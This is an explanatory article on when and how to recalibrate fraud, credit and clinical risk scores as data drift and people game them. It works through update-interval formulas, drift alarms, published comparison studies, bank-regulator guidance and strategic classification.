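Tocker uses score matching to estimate how many blocked payments were fraudulent, and reports acceptable errors in several cases. Letting through a small random sample of payments that would otherwise be blocked can test whether such an estimate works for a particular scorer. This test has to be repeated, because gaming can change the risk among blocked payments without changing anything the lender records about them.

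### Fitting the score to harmless traffic

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, Cisco, July 2026) proposes calibrating scores with harmless items alone, because attacks change quickly and are hard to label, while harmless traffic is plentiful and changes more slowly. The method ties each score to a false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that score at least that high. A score of 0.3 corresponds to a rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. The method refits this scale to each retrained model, so a rule that blocks everything above 0.5 should keep blocking 1 in 1,000 harmless items.

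To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, the scorer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

harmless items. For a rate of 0.1% and an error of 25%, that is 64,000.

Berlin fitted the scale to 59,706 honest payments from the European card data and tested it on 139,315 others. The false-positive rate was 0.1005% against a target of 0.1%, and 0.0093% against a target of 0.01%. The second rate is based on only 13 wrongly flagged payments. Both sets came from the same two days, so the test doesn't show how accurate the scale stays as honest customers' habits change.

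The score is no longer a probability of harm. In Berlin's test, a cut-off of 0.5 flagged 83% of frauds. At the data's fraud rate of 0.172%, a million payments would include about 1,430 frauds and 1,000 honest payments above the cut-off, so 59% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent. If fraudsters adapted until the model flagged only 20% of frauds, that share would fall to 26%, even with the same cut-off and false-positive rate. A scorer therefore can't compare such a score with a cost threshold like 4.8%.

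Subtraction can recover the average risk of payments that score above a cut-off. If 2,430 payments in a million score above a cut-off of 0.5 and about 1,000 of them should be honest, the other 1,430 are probably fraudulent, which gives an average risk of about 59%. This method needs no fraud labels, but it doesn't count fraud below the cut-off, where people gaming the score try to stay.

Selective labels also affect honest payments. The scorer blocks the honest payments needed to calibrate the top of the scale, and blocked payments can't simply be counted as honest because most of them may be fraud. Letting 5% of blocked payments through would add about 50 honest payments per million, enough to estimate the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 to within about 28%.

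## How often should a score be recalibrated?

A scorer that can get usable labels still has to decide when to refit its calibration curve. It can do so on fixed dates, as the developers of the British heart-risk model QRISK do every year, according to Jenkins and colleagues. It can also refit when an alarm signals drift, continuously as outcomes arrive, or only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In published tests, regular recalibration usually helps when risk is changing and can do damage when it isn't. The people being scored could not react to an update in any of those tests.

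### What a schedule costs

Suppose that an update costs K and makes the score accurate. Miscalibration then costs a per day after one day, 2a after two days, and so on. With T days between updates, the average daily cost is

$$C(T) = \frac{aT}{2} + \frac{K}{T}, \quad\text{which is lowest at}\quad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}}$$

If K is 2,000 and a is 10, the best interval is 20 days and the average cost is 200 a day. Updating every 10 or 40 days would cost 250 a day, so a rough estimate of a is good enough.

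The daily cost of miscalibration grows roughly linearly if the calibration curve drifts as a random walk. A small calibration error changes decisions only for items near the cut-off, where each wrong decision costs little, so the total cost is roughly proportional to the square of the error. In a random walk, the average squared error grows in proportion to time. If the curve instead moves steadily in one direction, the daily cost grows as bt², and the best interval between recalibrations is the cube root of 3K/(2b).

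Late labels can add more to the cost than a poor schedule does, though they don't change the best interval. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, a new curve is already 30 days out of date. If *a* is 10, this delay adds 300 per day to the cost, whatever the interval.

Updates also add random error. If the true risk in a band scored at 4% has risen to 5%, the old score is off by one percentage point. A new estimate from n labels has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/n), which falls below one point only when n exceeds 475. With fewer labels in the band, the old score is typically closer to the truth than the new estimate.

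If each update uses only the labels gathered since the last one, a longer interval gives it more labels. The daily loss from random error is then v/T for some constant v, and the best interval becomes √(2(K + v)/a). Even if updates are free (K = 0), they shouldn't happen too often, because each would rely on too few labels.

### When people respond to each update

The formula treats a as fixed, but an update may itself prompt people to adapt. Suppose that their adaptation eventually costs the scorer D a day and that it builds up like this after each update:

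$$\text{daily cost after } t \text{ days} = D\,(1 - e^{-t/s})$$

Here s measures how long people take to adapt, and 63% of the damage returns within s days of an update. A single update can prevent at most D × s of damage compared with never updating. If that is less than K, updating is never worthwhile.

The table keeps K at 2,000 and sets D at 400. The simple formula uses D/s, the rate at which costs rise immediately after an update.

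| Time to adapt, s | Simple formula's interval | Its daily cost | Best interval | Its daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 20 days | 185 | 24 days | 182 |
| 10 days | 10 days | 347 | 17 days | 325 |
| 4 days | 6 days | about 520 | Never update | 400 |

As people adapt faster, the score needs more frequent updates, until they adapt so fast that updating is pointless. If people also get better at adapting with practice, s shrinks with each update and the scorer moves down the table.

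A scorer in the bottom row could still gain by making updates cheaper. If automation cut K to 100, the best interval would be about 1.6 days, provided outcomes arrived that quickly. The assumption that D stays the same is also pessimistic. If people react mildly enough for repeated recalibration to settle, each round does less damage than the last, so a few updates may be worth their cost even if an endless series isn't.

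### Fixed schedules in clinical tests

In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) compared quarterly updates with one-off updates and none by simulating patients over five quarters. They fitted each original model to 10,000 people and repeated every scenario 600 times. For the one-off updates, they imagined seven analysts who each chose a different date.

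When the yearly event rate fell from 5% to 2%, the calibration intercept of the unchanged model moved further from zero every quarter. A one-off update helped at some dates, but quarterly updates kept the intercept closer to zero overall. When the event rate stayed constant, every kind of update made calibration worse, because the updates fitted only noise.

Recalibration was less effective when a new treatment changed who was at risk. In one version of this scenario, the later intercepts were between −0.58 and −1.18 without updating, between −0.25 and −0.33 with quarterly recalibration, and within 0.02 of zero with quarterly refitting. But refitting needs enough data, and in a harder version, where the treatment also went to people with a second illness, it was possible in only 5% to 32% of the simulated datasets, depending on the quarter. In that version, quarterly recalibration produced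 better intercepts than quarterly refitting.

The researchers also updated a model that predicts death from COVID-19, using the records of a million British patients. They updated it on each period's data and tested it on the next period's.

| Period predicted | Intercept, no update | Intercept, recalibrated | Intercept, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 |
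| February–April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 |

An intercept of 3.16 means that about 24 times as many people died as the model predicted. The researchers had recalibrated the model on data from the quiet late summer and early autumn, just before a large winter wave. The original model, fitted to the first wave, was off by a factor of only 1.75. Refitting did better that winter, probably because the refitted model also used recent local case rates.

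Fraud can come in waves. A scorer that recalibrates during a lull will understate the risk when the attacks resume. A fraud ring that knew the recalibration schedule could exploit this by pausing while the scorer collected its labels.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, which found no advantage in full refits, also varied the interval between updates and the amount of past data used. Frequent recalibration performed best and was the least sensitive to both choices.

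### Continuous updating

As K approaches zero, the simple formula implies continuous updating. In practice this usually means refitting the curve to a sliding window of recent outcomes. A shorter window follows changes faster, but its estimates are noisier because it contains fewer outcomes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* uses a window of the latest 2,000 patients for a COVID-19 model.

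*Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* tests sliding-window recalibration on simulated intrusion sensors whose background noise slowly increases. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate rose to 11.1% against a target of 5%. The sliding window cut it to 3.3%, which is stricter than necessary and may cause the sensors to miss some intrusions. Because the noise did not adapt to the sensors, the test is a better guide to seasonal drift than to drift caused by people gaming their scores.

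### Drift alarms

Repeated calibration tests eventually produce a false alarm even if nothing changes, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains. If a team tests every day and updates the score whenever p < 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days, assuming the tests are independent. A stable score would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

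Farran's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that calibration is stable. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The alarm sounds when the stake has grown 20-fold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for as long as the score is in use.

In simulations, Farran's alarm took an average of 77 observations to detect an abrupt change, 189 to detect a gradual one, and 1,919 to detect one that began in one part of the data and spread. The last case looks most like gaming, which a few people usually discover before others copy them. ADWIN, an established drift detector, took 27, 27 and 115 observations respectively and raised fewer false alarms in this test, but it has no lifetime guarantee. The simulated outcomes were continuous quantities, so the delays may be quite different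 for yes-or-no harms. Farran's alarm also becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, and it can go off when calibration improves.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed an alarm for yes-or-no outcomes. The scorer first chooses a change worth detecting, such as a doubling of the odds of harm. For each outcome it calculates

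$$W_t = \ln\frac{P(\text{outcome if the odds have doubled})}{P(\text{outcome if the score is right})}, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t)$$

For a payment scored 10%, doubling the odds of fraud raises the risk to 18.2%. A fraudulent payment adds 0.60 to the running total, and an honest one subtracts 0.095. The total tends to fall back to zero if the score is right, but if the odds have doubled, it climbs by an average of 0.03 per payment until it crosses a limit that the scorer sets by simulation.

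In their tests, Franck and colleagues used an alarm limit that produced a false alarm once every 205 to 234 steps on average. At that limit, the alarm took between 14 and 43 steps to detect a doubling or halving of the odds or of the calibration slope. It took 37 steps to detect a doubling of the odds when each step had one item.

Those items had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every payment had a score of 0.1%, each outcome would give about a hundredth as much evidence of a doubling, so detecting it would take roughly 3,700 payments instead of 37. The scorer would also need a stricter limit, since a false alarm every 200 payments would be too frequent. A merchant with a million payments a month handles 3,700 in about three hours, but may wait weeks to learn which were fraudulent.

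A separate version of the alarm checks for a flatter calibration curve, the usual result when only harmful agents game a score, but it can't identify the cause. After an alarm, Franck and colleagues recommend asking whether someone has changed the model, whether conditions differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of item have appeared. Their fallback is to recalibrate on recent data.

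*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes an alarm that updates the whole calibration curve as outcomes arrive. When the error passes a threshold, the alarm also selects a recent stable stretch of data for recalibration. Another method in the review estimates calibration without outcomes, using summaries such as the average score. Gaming could easily distort this method's estimates because it lowers scores without lowering risk.

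### Alarms against yearly updates

The most direct comparison of schedules uses 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) trained a model on loans made before 2010 to predict default, then tested four policies on each of the next nine years. They set a penalty of 5 units for retraining and 1 for recalibration.

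The triggered policy measured how far the loans' features had shifted. After a moderate shift, it recalibrated the model only if the calibration error was high. After a severe shift, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if calibration or ranking had become poor. "Volatility" in the table is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUROC and ECE.

| Policy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
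|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered | 0.641 | 3.2% | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration kept scores almost as well calibrated as retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. Retraining was worth the extra cost if the lender also needed better ranking. The triggered policy achieved much of the same improvement in ranking but improved calibration little.

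Rahman and Tabassum emphasise the triggered policy's low volatility. But their measure counts changes in reliability, including improvements, so a score that stayed ten points too high every year could have a volatility of zero. When they counted only years in which reliability got worse, yearly retraining was the steadiest policy. They also chose the triggered policy's thresholds to give low volatility over the same nine years, which biases the comparison in its favour. With so few years, the uncertainty ranges for all four policies overlap.

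The cost comparison is also uneven. The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which should account for 7 of its 12 units at the stated costs. The other 5 probably cover the initial training, which the comparison doesn't count for the frozen and recalibrated models. A version with one fewer recalibration had an ECE of 2.6%, so the additional recalibration made average calibration worse.

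A real lender couldn't have followed the yearly schedules exactly. The study corrected each year's scores using the outcomes of the previous year's loans, but a lender can't know by January whether someone who borrowed in December will default. The test also doesn't show how borrowers would have reacted to each policy, because it uses the same loan records for all of them.

### Choosing an update with few labels

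A scorer with a small budget may have to choose between leaving a model alone, recalibrating it with a few labels and paying for a full refit. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, treat this as an investment decision. They score each option by

$$U = -E[\text{MSE}] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sigma^2_{\text{risk}} - \frac{\theta}{2}\,\sigma^2_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

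MSE is the mean squared error that the option would leave. Risk is the variation from sampling. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about how far the model has drifted, and so about how well a correction will work. λ and θ measure how much the user dislikes risk and ambiguity, respectively.

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the model's errors at regular intervals after training.
2. Extrapolate them to the date of the decision.
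3. Estimate what each option would achieve with the same budget. Refitting uses part of it for training, while recalibration uses part of it for labels.
4. Treat recalibration and refitting as two investments, calculate the best split between them, and choose the one with the larger share. Keep the old model only if neither is expected to beat it.

The researchers set λ and θ large enough that the method would rarely recommend an update right after training, when there has been almost no drift.

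In a simulation, the expected error was 0.133 for the old model, 0.092 after recalibration and 0.073 after refitting. The method still selected recalibration because its error varied less than refitting's. That choice comes from the investment split. At the values of λ and θ the researchers plotted, the penalties in the formula are far too small to outweigh refitting's lower error, so a user who only maximised U would refit.

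The method did better on Australian electricity data, where two states joined their power grids in 1997. It recommended recalibration before the change and refitting afterwards. After the change, refitting gave a mean squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.73 for recalibration and 1.37 for the old model.

These errors are in a quantity estimated from the predictions, such as how demand responds to price, not in the calibration of a probability. A fraud team could use the expected cost of wrong decisions instead, but it would still be extrapolating from past drift, which is a poor guide to when fraudsters will discover a new trick.

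### What bank regulators expect

American bank regulators don't prescribe an interval for recalibration. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, lets the frequency of monitoring reports vary with the model, its importance and the availability of new data. If results persistently fall outside the limits a bank has set, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted".

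The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Under the guidance, monitoring should account for changes in products, clients and market conditions. The list doesn't mention people learning to beat a model, although a bank could reasonably count that as a change in its clients.

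The guidance covers conventional fraud and credit models but excludes generative and agentic AI, so it may not cover guard models built on language models. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

### Updating faster or slower than the people scored

How often a scorer updates can also change how people game the score. In the usual model of strategic classification, the scorer moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on who updates more slowly.

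If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it and write messages that get through. If it instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, they need messages that will get through after it retrains. The side that changes more slowly therefore acts as the leader, because it has to plan for the other's response.

In one study, groups of ride-hailing drivers deliberately logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and logged back on when fares had risen.

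Both sides can gain when the people scored lead. In one of the paper's examples, the scorer predicts a quantity from a feature by linear regression, and people can raise the feature by up to 2 units. With the feature's variance and true weight both set at 1, if everyone raises it by μ, the best-fitting weight is

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+\mu^2}$$

so each person's predicted value rises by μ/(1 + μ²).

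| Who leads | Increase in the feature | Weight | People's gain | Scorer's added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People scored | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the scorer leads, people treat the feature's weight as fixed and raise the feature as far as they can. If the people being scored lead instead, they hold back, because further gaming would make the scorer reduce that weight.

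The regression in this example has no constant term, which is a weakness. Everyone moves by the same amount, so adding a constant would remove the error completely, regardless of who led.

Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression, where only people with the bad label adapt. They prove that neither side does worse when the people being scored lead. In simulations with the same limit of 2, both sides did better when 50% or 90% of people had the bad label, but there was no difference at 10%. Harm is usually rarer than 10% in fraud and moderation, so the benefit there may be small or absent. The simulations measured average loss, not calibration, and weren't used to find the best update interval.

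The result also treats the people scored as a single group that learns from how the scorer responds. A lone borrower has no reason to hold back, since one person's restraint barely changes the next model. If everyone in the regression example reasoned that way, they would all raise the feature by 2, and fast updates would produce the same outcome for both sides as when the scorer led.

This is why the advice here can differ from the earlier argument for committing to a flatter rule. Commitment suits a scorer that faces many separate people, such as ordinary borrowers, and can resist refitting its rule. Updating quickly helps more against an organised group that is large enough to shift the next model, slow to change its methods, and aware that the scorer will react.

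Recalibrating faster than the scored group adapts requires labels that arrive between the group's moves. An email provider may get spam reports within hours. A card issuer's fraud reports arrive too late, so the issuer adapts more slowly than the fraudsters. It should choose a blocking rule based on how well the rule will work after fraudsters respond. It can still recalibrate any separately reported probabilities whenever it has enough new labels.
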